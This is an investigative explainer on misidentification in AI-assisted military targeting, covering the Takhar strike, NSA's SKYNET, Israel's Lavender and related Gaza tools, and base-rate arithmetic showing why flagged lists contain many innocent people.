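A February 2025 Associated Press (AP) investigation examined the Israeli military's use of commercial AI in Gaza and Lebanon. According to the version in Fortune (2025), the military uses AI to search intercepted communications and surveillance for suspicious speech or behavior, and its use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology rose steeply after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023.

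The Israeli military made heavy use of transcription and translation tools, as well as OpenAI models, according to Microsoft data reviewed by AP and reported in Manila Bulletin's *How US tech giants supplied Israel with AI models*. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription model, can make up text, including violent rhetoric. But the data don't show which OpenAI models the military used, so they provide no evidence that text invented by Whisper led to an Israeli strike.

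An Israeli intelligence officer told AP about two errors of other kinds. One came from machine translation from Arabic into Hebrew. An Arabic word for a transaction can also mean the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade, and the software used the wrong meaning. The person checking the translation missed the error at first, but the officer happened to be there and noticed it. Otherwise, people who had only talked about a transaction could have ended up on target lists.

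The second error involved a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals", attached to several people's profiles. It was an exam list of at least 1,000 high school students in one area of Gaza, but the targeting system had treated the names in it as potential fighters. The officer said the spreadsheet was the only incriminating evidence in those profiles, and that the people could have been wrongly flagged if nobody had caught the mistake.

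The Israeli military told AP that its analysts use AI to help identify targets and then examine them independently with high-ranking officers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft, OpenAI allegedly aided Israeli targeting in Gaza through AI cloud services*. The officer's account partly supports this, since a person caught both errors. But in the translation case the assigned checker had missed the error, and we can't tell from two examples how many others went unnoticed.

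The story changed as others summarized it. The officer had described an error that somebody caught, but OECD's *US Tech-Enabled AI Errors Lead to Wrongful Killings in Gaza and Lebanon* (2025), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the students among the cases of wrongful targeting that resulted in civilian casualties.

### The Takhar strike of September 2010

The fullest public account of a wrong attribution is *The Takhar attack* (2011), Kate Clark's study for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research organization in Kabul. She interviewed survivors, witnesses, police, Afghan officials and senior officers of the US Special Forces unit that carried out the strike.

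The operation began with a detainee in US custody, whose information led analysts to a relative, Muhammad Amin. Amin was the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of Takhar, a post in the parallel government the Taliban ran there. Analysts monitored phones to map Amin's contacts among the Taliban and the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, an allied armed group. One of the numbers Amin called was in Kabul.

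The analysis seems to have been right up to this point. But the analysts then came to believe that somebody had passed the Kabul phone's SIM card to Amin, according to passages from the study quoted in emptywheel's blog post *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011). The man using the SIM card called himself Zabet Amanullah, which they took for an alias.

Zabet Amanullah was the phone's real user, speaking under his own name. He was a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001 and later researched war crimes for a human rights project. The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'* describes him living openly in Kabul, where he studied English and computing and owned part of a pharmacy. In the summer of 2010 he went to Takhar to help his nephew run for parliament.

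On September 2, aircraft attacked a car in the nephew's six-car convoy. That day, ISAF Joint Command's *Coalition forces conduct precision strike against senior IMU member in Takhar province* (2010) announced that the NATO-led force had killed or injured eight to 12 insurgents, after "careful planning to ensure no civilians were present". Clark found that the attack had killed Amanullah and nine other civilians, all of them campaign workers. The military had assumed that everyone traveling with its target was one of his fighters, so its mistake about one phone led it to count the others as fighters too.

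The military never accepted this. The Special Forces officers told Clark that the technical evidence was irrefutable. When she pressed them about the real Amanullah, they answered that they had been "targeting the telephones", not tracking a name. General David Petraeus, the overall commander, said in a television interview that "we didn't think", "we knew", and cited days of continuous surveillance and other "very precise" intelligence (reproduced in Clark, *Kill or Capture 3*, 2011). A NATO spokesman told NPR that the force had tracked the man for nearly six months, and that later intelligence had confirmed Amin's death (*Afghan Raids Common, But What If Target Is Wrong?*, 2011). The military said it had further proof but couldn't publish it without exposing its methods.

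Outsiders can't examine secret evidence, but the evidence the military described doesn't establish who had the phone. Aerial surveillance can show where a man went and whom he met, but six months of it will follow the wrong man if the tracking began with the wrong phone. The spokesman also cited confirmation from a family member and intelligence that Amin had been a shadow governor, according to *Murky Identities and Ties Hinder NATO’s Hunt for Afghan Insurgents, Report Says* (2011). Clark agrees that Amin held the post but disputes that he was Amanullah.

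The strongest evidence for Clark's account is that Amin was still alive. Michael Semple, a Taliban expert then at Harvard, met him in Pakistan in March 2011. He carried an identity card in Amin's name and described family relationships that matched the Special Forces' own notes. An impostor might have managed some of that, but *Pretty Unreal* (Foust, 2011) quotes Clark's organization explaining that it also checked his biography with two other independent sources. Amin said that he and Amanullah had spoken on the phone about two days before the strike. If so, the analysts had mistaken two men who were in phone contact for one person.

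Analysts could probably have told them apart by checking whether a real person called Zabet Amanullah existed. Clark told NPR that any local official in Takhar could have answered that question. Asking officials might have risked a leak, but analysts could have learned a lot without asking anyone, because Amanullah appeared in media coverage of the campaign. According to The Independent, passport stamps also put him in India for medical treatment when intelligence staff believed their target was running operations in northern Afghanistan.

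The Special Forces apparently knew little about the province. According to Daily Kos' *A Targeted Killing*, they told Clark they had never heard of Qazi Kabir, the province's governor from 2003 to 2005 and Amanullah's old commander and later rival.

We can't tell from the Takhar case how often this happens. Nader Nadery of the Afghan Independent Human Rights Commission, who investigated such complaints, said in 2011 that NATO had become much more precise and hit the right target most of the time. The Takhar case is unusual partly because Clark was able to find the living man and get the officers to explain their reasoning.

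### How one wrong link affects the next

Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure who has a phone, 95 percent sure of a voice match and 85 percent sure of a translation. If the case depends on all three judgments and they are independent, the chance that all three are right is only about 73 percent (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85). People later in the process can't see this if the system passes on only the most likely answer at each stage. The translator sees the name "Anton" but not that the analyst was only 90 percent sure of it, and the next analyst sees an English sentence but not the other possible meaning.

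Software can pass on such an error without anyone rereading the original. According to Manila Bulletin, Microsoft's tools can search transcribed text for conversations in which people give each other directions, and the Israeli military can then cross-reference the results with its own AI systems to pinpoint a location. A misheard street name could therefore produce a precise but wrong location.

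The links are often not independent either, because staff use the result of one check as the reference for the next. Suppose they believe Anton still has his old phone and save a recording from it as a sample of his voice, but the speaker is Pavel. From then on, whenever Pavel calls, the software will correctly match his voice to the sample but identify him as Anton.

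## How many people are wrongly flagged when a system sorts a whole population?

Anton came to the army's attention because somebody recorded a call. Other systems begin without a suspect, scoring everybody in a population and listing the people who most resemble known fighters. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that Israeli military tools in Gaza, for example, apparently rely on continuous surveillance of all its Palestinian residents. In a search this wide, a system that wrongly flags only one innocent person in a hundred can still produce a list on which a third of the people are innocent.

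### The formula for precision

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on the base rate, the detection rate (the share of members the system flags) and the false-positive rate (the share of non-members it flags).

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The top of the fraction gives the members on the list, and the bottom gives everybody on it.

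In a hypothetical territory, 20,000 of 1,000,000 adults are fighters in an armed group, a base rate of 2 percent. The system detects 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other adults. It therefore flags 18,000 fighters and 9,800 of the 980,000 people who are not fighters. About 35 percent of the 27,800 people flagged are not fighters, so the system's precision is about 65 percent.

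Either 1 percent or 35 percent could be called this system's "error rate". Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* reports a 10 percent "false positive rate" for Lavender. In this territory, that rate would mean 98,000 wrong flags if taken literally, but only 2,780 if it meant the share of wrong entries on a list of 27,800.

People often confuse a test's detection rate with the chance that a positive result is correct, even when their job depends on the difference. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the example of a breast cancer test that detects 80 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy women. If 1 percent of the women have cancer, about 7 percent of those who test positive have it. Physicians asked for that percentage have given the detection rate instead.

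Precision also changes when an army moves the same software to another place. If half of the 1,000 men seen at a training camp are members, the system flags 450 members and five non-members, so only about 1 percent of its flags are wrong. In a quiet province with 2,000 members among 1,000,000 adults, about 85 percent of its flags are wrong. An army that measured the share of wrong flags at the camp would badly underestimate the share in the province.

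*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how accurate the tools that US courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial would have to be. The calculation uses the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. At a 2 percent base rate, half of all flags are correct if this ratio is 49, three quarters if it is 147, and 90 percent if it is 441. The invented system has a ratio of 90. For 90 percent of its flags to be correct, it would have to cut its false-positive rate from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent without detecting fewer members.

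Pollanen estimates that the court tools have ratios of only between about 2 and 6. At a 2 percent base rate, 89 percent of flags would be wrong even with a ratio of 6. Predicting a future crime is a different task from recognizing a current fighter, so the estimate is little evidence of how well military systems perform, but it suggests that the invented system is fairly good.

Rescaling the scores so that, for example, 88 percent of people with a score of 0.88 are members wouldn't solve the problem. Pollanen proves that rescaling that keeps people in the same order can't make the system any better at telling members from non-members.

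### What a second check removes

The list of 27,800 people might still be useful if analysts checked it before anybody proposed an attack. How much a check helps depends mainly on whether it uses new information.

Suppose the system flagged Pavel because his phone makes night trips to a district where fighters live. An independent check could use his employer's delivery records, or a recent call in which he talks about insulin. A dependent check would return to the same phone records and confirm the trips. An analyst could do this carefully and still approve nearly every error, because the trips are real but the system's explanation for them is wrong.

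The following figures for the invented territory assume that the independent check removes 80 percent of the errors and the dependent check removes 20 percent. They also assume that each check wrongly removes 5 percent of the real members.

| Check | Non-members left | Members left | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,800 | 18,000 | 35% |
| Independent information | 1,960 | 17,100 | 10% |
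| Same data as the system | 7,840 | 17,100 | 31% |
| Sex only | 4,900 | 18,000 | 21% |

The last row assumes that all members are men, that the wrong flags fall evenly on men and women, and that the reviewer removes every woman. The reviewer's check of sex can then remove at most about half of the errors, because men who aren't members still pass it. It will probably remove fewer, since software trained on male members will tend to flag men. If men make up 90 percent of the wrong flags, 33 percent of the list is still wrong after the check.

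Repeated observations of the same behavior provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) roughly estimates that a year of daily observations is worth only about six independent ones if a person's behavior stays similar for about a month at a time. A driver who works the same route all year gives an analyst 365 records of one fact, and the analyst can easily mistake them for separate reasons for suspicion.

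Reviewing the whole list takes about 154 hours at 20 seconds a case and 27,800 hours at one hour a case. A hundred analysts could finish the quick review in an hour and a half, but the longer one would take them 28 days at ten hours a day.

A reviewer can notice a woman's voice or name in 20 seconds, but finding out who has recently used a phone takes longer, and even an hour may not be enough. Some of the information will be out of date after 28 days, though, so an army can't simply check the whole list and then attack. It could check fewer cases properly and hold off attacking the others until it has time to check them. Elliott similarly argues in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the output of Israel's tools could be a useful start for targeting work if enough analysts investigated each recommendation.

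### Moving the threshold

As with voice matching, a lower threshold finds more members but also flags more non-members. The middle row below is the original example, and the other two show what might happen if staff moved the threshold:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | People flagged | Share wrong | Members missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.2% | 13,960 | 14% | 8,000 |
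| Middle | 90% | 1% | 27,800 | 35% | 2,000 |
| Low | 97% | 5% | 68,400 | 72% | 600 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 1,400 members and 39,200 non-members to the list, or 28 wrongly flagged people for every additional fighter. The people added are much more likely to be wrongly flagged than those already on the list, so an army that lowers its threshold because it has run out of targets can't assume that its earlier error rate still applies. IEMed (2025), published by the European Institute of the Mediterranean, also identifies the choice of threshold as a factor in how well a bombing campaign distinguishes between people.

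There can be good reasons for a low threshold. *Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025) argues that a search for rare but very dangerous people has to avoid missing them, so it will flag many innocent people, and a second step must then narrow the results. That makes sense if the second step is further investigation, but the same threshold is much harder to defend if a flag leads almost directly to an attack.

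Some systems count suspicious features instead of calculating a score. In Pollanen's 2025 example, a system checks 1,000 features, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. In a city of a million innocent people, it would wrongly flag about 226, because any 15 features are enough. Matching 15 particular features by chance would be practically impossible. If the army doubled the number of features and kept the threshold at 15, the system would wrongly flag more than 80,000 people.

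The errors also fall mainly on people whom the army watches closely. Pollanen compares two neighborhoods of 100,000 innocent people each. A person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching any given feature in the first neighborhood and a 2 percent chance in the second, where surveillance is heavier. If the system flags anyone who matches at least three of 100 features, it wrongly flags about 1,400 people in the first neighborhood and 32,300 in the second. Pollanen hasn't tested the model on real surveillance data, and the calculations assume that features are independent, which real ones would not be. According to the paper, correlated features would tend to increase the number of false alerts.

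### Wrong labels and a loose definition of "member"

To train such a system, an army gives it examples that somebody has labeled as members or non-members. If some labels are wrong, the software learns to look for the wrong people. For example, if old reports wrongly list several hospital drivers as weapons couriers, the software may learn to treat frequent night trips to hospitals as a sign of membership and flag other drivers too. Even if every label is right, the software may learn to look for a feature that the known members share but that has nothing to do with fighting, such as using a particular phone company.

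Wrong labels can also hide the errors they cause. Suppose old reports mislabel 2,000 of the 9,800 wrongly flagged people as members. If the army tests its system against those reports, it will count these 2,000 as correctly flagged and conclude that 28 percent of the list is wrong, when the true figure is 35 percent.

Another problem is how the system defines "member". Elliott gives the example of a model that flags men of fighting age connected to someone in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. Where Hamas governs, this could include a clerk's brother. Elliott writes that killing someone based solely on such an output would be reckless and "undeniably criminal".

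In the invented territory, suppose the army also counts 30,000 teachers, clerks and other civilian employees of the group as members. The system still detects 90 percent of the members, who now number 50,000, and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, so it flags 54,500 people. By the army's definition, only 17 percent of them are wrongly flagged, so the system seems to have improved. But only 18,000 are fighters, and the other 67 percent are people the army wasn't originally looking for.

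The definition also matters legally. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes that belonging to a suspect network isn't enough to make a person a lawful target. A system can therefore correctly identify someone's connections and still propose an unlawful attack.

### How SKYNET scored Pakistani phones

The best-documented real system of this kind is SKYNET, a program of the US National Security Agency (NSA). NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of top-secret slides leaked by Edward Snowden, describes an attempt to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Analysts started with a few phones that the agency attributed to couriers and looked for other phones used in similar ways.

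They scored about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and nowhere else except Afghanistan. SKYNET used metadata, records of calls and locations without the content of conversations. A second presentation, described by The Intercept (2015), traces these records to major Pakistani phone companies and lists some of the behavior that interested the NSA: frequent swapping of SIM cards or handsets, phones that only received calls, overnight trips and visits to airports. The software used 80 features in total.

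The NSA had only seven known courier phones. To test the method, analysts repeatedly hid one of the seven, trained the software on the other six, and checked how highly it scored the hidden one. For comparison, they used 100,000 random Pakistani phones and assumed that none belonged to a target, which is reasonable because couriers are rare.

Their first method compared each phone with the average courier and worked badly. Much better was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. The table shows the false-positive rate at the threshold where the software missed half of the couriers, and how many of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under NSA surveillance:

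| Method | False-positive rate | Already under surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 0.64 expected |
| Average courier, all features | 20% | Not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 5 |
| Random forest, more training phones | 0.008% | 21 |

To find the extra training phones, analysts searched one NSA office's reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in them and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. This could easily produce wrong labels, since a report about a courier may also give the number of a relative or of someone analysts had ruled out. Choosing phones by their travel also partly decided in advance what the software would learn. The false-positive rate fell sharply, but the software scored slightly worse on a measure of how near the top it ranked the hidden courier.

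A false-positive rate of 0.18 percent across 55 million phones means 99,000 wrong flags, and a rate of 0.008 percent means 4,400. We don't know how many couriers there were. If we assume, for illustration, that there were 500 and the software found half of them, about one flag in 400 would be right at the higher rate and one in 19 at the lower.

The NSA took the 21 phones already under surveillance as a sign that it was "on the right track". Chance would produce far fewer, so the software had clearly picked up something that interested the agency. But the check isn't independent. Analysts may have put those phones under surveillance because of the same travel patterns, and being under surveillance doesn't make somebody a courier. The check also doesn't show whether the users of the other 479 phones were couriers.

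In the slides' main example, the highest-scoring phone that traveled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and his job required him to travel and meet militants. The slide lists him as both a member of al-Qaeda and an Al Jazeera employee. The Intercept reported that Zaidan "absolutely" denied being a member. He was already listed in a US database of suspected terrorists, so the software's result agreed with an earlier judgment for which the slides give no evidence. His phone may well have moved like a courier's, as might the phone of any reporter covering the same subject.

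### The dispute over SKYNET

In 2016, Ars Technica published a critical investigation of the program. Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, was one of the program's main critics. According to Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), he objected that there were very few known terrorists to train the software on, and that the results would be worthless if the NSA had tested it on the same records it was trained on.

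The first objection is strong because, with only seven phones, a measured detection rate of about half is compatible with a true rate of 20 percent or 80 percent. The seven may also have belonged to one kind of courier, in which case the software would miss the others. Ball's second objection is weaker for the courier phones because, according to the slides, analysts held each one out of training before testing on it. The slides don't make clear whether the analysts also kept the random phones used for training separate from those used for testing.

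Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* repeats the figure of 99,000 false positives, which was calculated from the higher of the test's two false-positive rates and is not a count of people on a target list. If analysts looked only at the 500 highest-scoring phones, they saw at most 500 false positives.

There is also no public proof that a SKYNET score alone led to a drone strike. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the information. Michael Hayden, its former director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but this could refer to many uses of phone records, including tracking someone analysts had identified another way. Just Security considers it more likely that such scores were one of several sources available to analysts and commanders. The other sources would support a score only if they were independent of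 it, which would exclude trips that an analyst noticed after seeing a high score.

Zaidan sued the US government because he believed SKYNET had put him on its "Kill List". In *Zaidan v. Trump*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the link between the two lists "mere speculation" and noted that he hadn't alleged that anyone on the SKYNET list had been targeted in a strike. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018) explains that the court was deciding whether his claim of injury was plausible enough for him to sue. It didn't hear evidence about how the NSA had used the scores, so the ruling leaves open whether the scores played a part in strikes.

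## What happened in Gaza when identity checks were shortened?

Officers who worked with Lavender, a system similar to SKYNET, say that its scores led directly to the bombing of homes in Gaza. The main account of the system is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told Abraham that the army stopped checking most of the people Lavender marked, except to confirm that they were male. The Israeli military denies this and says its rules require an analyst to examine every target independently.

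### How the army approved a person before the war

In earlier wars, the army used the term "human target" for a senior militant whom it was prepared to kill at home even with civilians around. An officer first had to "incriminate" the man by cross-checking the evidence that he was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, finding his address and contact details, and establishing when he was at home. The list had only a few dozen names, so staff could handle them one at a time. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) adds that staff discussed each case and a legal adviser signed it off.

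*Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, describes similar rules for the army's "target bank", its stock of people and places to attack. Analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to approve it.

After the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the Israeli army made every member of Hamas's military wing a human target, regardless of rank. But it didn't know who most of the junior members were. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said Israel hadn't routinely tracked them before the war.

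The government also wanted more targets. About 48 hours into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, according to an Israeli newspaper account quoted in Ben Daniel's strongly critical analysis, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026). The chief of staff answered that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets.

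The army used Lavender to target people and the Gospel to target buildings and other sites. The Gospel is software that searches intercepts, satellite images and other data and proposes the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. A former chief of staff said analysts used to find 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while the machine produced 100 a day. In November 2023, the military announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. It also said the system reduced civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

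### What Lavender scored

Lavender gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. Its developers trained it on data about known members to find people with similar features. According to Dwoskin, features that could raise a score included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing address or phone number, and appearing by name in Hamas files.

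Some of these features become less useful once a war starts. Bombing makes people move, and they may lose or lend their phones. A family that has fled twice and borrowed a phone could resemble a militant's family just because of the war.

Four of the six officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. The number changed with the score threshold. B. said that commanders "really shouted" for more targets, and that on days when too few people had high enough scores, officers attacked people with lower ones. At times the army used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and the system began to mark police officers and civil defense workers as targets.

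According to a source who worked with the team that trained Lavender, the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers in the training data. The source worried that the software would therefore learn to treat ordinary civilian communication as a sign of Hamas membership.

### What the 10 percent error figure can mean

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found that Lavender had marked 90 percent of them correctly, and the army then approved general use of its lists. If that precision held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake.

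If Lavender wrongly flagged 3,700 people, its false-positive rate among all non-members in Gaza would be about 0.16 percent, close to SKYNET's 0.18 percent. So Lavender may have been quite selective and still have wrongly put thousands of people on the list.

Checking a random sample was sensible, and several hundred cases are enough for a useful estimate. If staff found 30 errors among 300 people, for example, the true error rate would probably be between 7 and 14 percent, or about 2,600 to 5,200 people on a list of 37,000.

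How staff defined an error matters more. Abraham describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas" but elsewhere takes the remaining 10 percent to be people outside Hamas's military wing. If staff accepted any affiliation, they would have counted a police officer employed by Hamas as a correct result, and more than 10 percent of the sample would not have been fighters.

The sample also couldn't show how accurate the list would be after officers lowered the threshold. And a militant's phone could belong to his brother a week after the check.

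According to The Guardian, the United States and Israel estimated before the war that Hamas's military wing had about 25,000 to 30,000 members. If 90 percent of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list at its longest were correctly marked, that makes 33,300, which is more than the whole wing. Islamic Jihad's fighters might account for the difference, or the estimates may have been too low. If neither is true, the list had a higher error rate than the sample or used a looser definition of a member.

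The Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, concludes from the 10 percent figure that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. That is a fair conclusion about the list, but it doesn't measure how many people were killed by mistake. The army didn't attack everyone on the list, and many of the people it killed were relatives and neighbors of men Lavender had marked.

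### What a reviewer did in 20 seconds

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, reviewed dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked whether the voice on the phone was male or female. The army assumed that the armed wings had no women, so a female voice meant that Lavender had probably made a mistake. If the voice was male, officers could bomb the man, subject to an estimate of civilian deaths.

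B. said officers had checked more at first but stopped once they saw that the system was usually right. Nobody required them to find out why the system had marked a person or to look at the raw intelligence.

B. also said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. A reviewer listening for a male voice would notice if the phone now belonged to the target's wife, but not if it belonged to another man.

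The officers described several kinds of people whom Lavender wrongly marked. The last column of the table suggests what an analyst with more time could have checked.

| Person | Why Lavender marked him | What could have revealed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer or civil defense worker | His communication patterns resembled a militant's | His job and duties |
| Relative of a militant | His communication patterns resembled a militant's | What the two men talked about |
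| Namesake | He had the same name and nickname as a militant | Date of birth, address or family |
| New user of an old phone | The device had once belonged to a militant | A recent call or photo showing who used it |

Dwoskin describes more varied practice. The army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. Analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation. But one soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times the only check was whether the target was male. This person thought halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but said "then they sometimes cut all the work".

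These accounts could all be true of different units, weeks or types of target. An officer who defended the practice to Abraham said it was worth an intelligence officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant. He accepted that the army would sometimes attack the wrong person when targeting junior men.

B. also defended relying on the software because he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Grief and anger can indeed distort an analyst's judgment, but the army could have held off attacking a man until somebody calm had time to check him. The average error rate is also a poor reason to skip a check when some errors are easy to find. For example, an officer who knew that Lavender tended to mark civil defense workers could have looked for them.

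Facial recognition left a different gap, because a correct match confirms who a person is but not that the file on him is up to date. Soldiers obtained live photos of people in their homes and compared them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. One soldier told Dwoskin the matches seemed accurate, but some of his colleagues worried that nobody was confirming that the people were still active members.

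### Bombing a home without confirming who was there

After Lavender marked a man, the army had to find him. Its surveillance systems could easily link each resident of Gaza to a family house, so officers often chose to attack people at home. One of their tools, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked large numbers of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them seemed to have entered his house.

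Fairly junior officers could decide whom to track. One told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people in one day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. In retrospect, he thought it had been a serious decision.

Hours could pass between the alert and the bombing. In one case, officers understood that their target was at home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then he had moved with his family to another house, but two other families with children were in the bombed building. Officers sometimes rechecked a target's location, but at other times they assumed he was still there because he had been there in the last few hours.

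This error can happen even if the identification was correct. Lavender may have correctly identified the man as a militant, and the tracker may have correctly placed him at home at 8 p.m., but a strike at 3 a.m. can still kill only other people if he has since left.

The army also estimated the number of civilians in a house without checking the house itself. According to Abraham's sources, software reduced the number of people who lived there before the war by the share of the neighborhood's residents who had apparently left. If half the neighborhood had left, the program counted a house of ten people as a house of five. In previous operations, staff had watched homes to check how many people were there.

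A soldier told Dwoskin of a similar calculation for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts used the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower to estimate how many people were still in the district, then divided this by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 percent or less, the software showed a green light, and a commander could decide whether to bomb. The count missed young children without phones and anyone whose battery was dead.

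A district average is also a poor guide to how many people are in any one house. If 25 percent of residents remain, the estimate for a house that normally holds ten is 2.5 people. But people who stay behind often shelter together, so one house may be empty while the next holds 20. One of Abraham's sources recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

After earlier assassinations, intelligence staff checked whether the target was dead and how many civilians had been killed. The officers said the army dropped this step for junior men marked by Lavender, to save time. The army therefore lost its best chance to learn whether the error rate from the early sample still applied.

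### How Unit 8200 replaced analysts with software

Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, developed Lavender after years of moving toward automation. Yossi Sariel, its commander from 2021, had written a book under a pen name in which he called people a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. He predicted that within five years technology could replace 80 percent of foreign-language analysts.

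By October 2023, about 60 percent of the unit's staff worked in engineering and other technical jobs, Dwoskin reports. The unit had cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI. An internal audit found that some of its Arabic software misunderstood important slang, a mistake an Arabic specialist might notice.

The unit's reports also didn't identify the sources of their information. An analyst could open the data behind a prediction, but senior commanders didn't learn whether a recommendation came from a person or an algorithm. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said. A commander who would have questioned an algorithm's prediction might accept it because it looked like an analyst's conclusion.

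Two former senior commanders blamed this emphasis on technology for part of Israel's failure to foresee the October 7 attack. An experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans for breaking into Israel but couldn't get a meeting with the unit's leaders in time. Others inside and outside the military disagree about the value of automation. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America argued that finding enemy forces faster makes wars shorter and less deadly. Some of the tools did save time, including one that searched satellite images for signs of buried rockets and did a week's work in 30 minutes. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, agreed that AI had transformed the pace of the work but didn't think it had transformed the quality.

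### The Israeli military's answer

The Israel Defense Forces, or IDF, put its reply to the Guardian on its own website. It makes these main points:

- Lavender is "not a system, but simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources about members of armed groups. It isn't a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack.
- The military doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether somebody is one. Its information systems are tools for analysts.
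- Analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own restrictions.
- For each target, staff must assess the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians individually. The military doesn't attack if the harm would be excessive, and commanders judge this on what they know before the strike.
- Most of the munitions it uses are precision-guided. Unguided bombs are standard in developed armies, and aircraft computers help pilots release them accurately.
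- Hamas hides its fighters and equipment among civilians. The military examines exceptional incidents and rejects any claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The version in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) also calls some of the claims "baseless in fact". The military later told the Washington Post that its tools had, "if anything", reduced harm to civilians and made the human-led process more accurate.

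Defense officials gave more detail in September 2026, after the documentary *NAZA*, named for the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, revived the dispute. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in Hebrew on the news site Ynet that they acknowledged using algorithms to incriminate people but said at least two humans are involved before any attack. Intelligence staff prepare the target, an intelligence officer approves it, and a commander in the operations branch must then approve it under the rules on opening fire at the time. A senior military source also dismissed a claim in the film that the army had approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians, saying the limits went no higher than a few dozen.

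### Which parts of each account the evidence supports

Much of the military's answer is compatible with the officers' accounts. Both say that a person approved each target, but the officers add that this person often knew almost nothing about it. A rule that analysts must examine each target doesn't show whether they did so on a night with hundreds of names. A second approval adds little if the commander relies on the same score as the intelligence officer.

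The military's claim that it doesn't use AI to predict who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI center, identified only as "Col. Yoav", described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said staff rank the results and choose a threshold, but stressed that people make the final decisions. The military may mean only that software alone never determines who is a terrorist. Elliott notes that the military doesn't seem to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

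The officers were describing their own work, and some admitted to things that reflect badly on them, such as adding 1,200 people to a tracker. They had good reason to stay anonymous, because describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel. But six people's accounts can't establish what the whole army did. At least one officer agreed to talk because a particular bombing had disturbed him, so the group may include more critics than a random sample would.

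Their accounts also conflict over dates. One officer said the army stopped bombing junior men on a large scale after a week or two. Others said the army approved Lavender's lists after about two weeks, and that "tens of thousands" of people went into the tracking systems a few weeks later. If the first officer is right, much of the bombing of junior men came before the army approved the lists, which would make Lavender less important than the headlines suggest.

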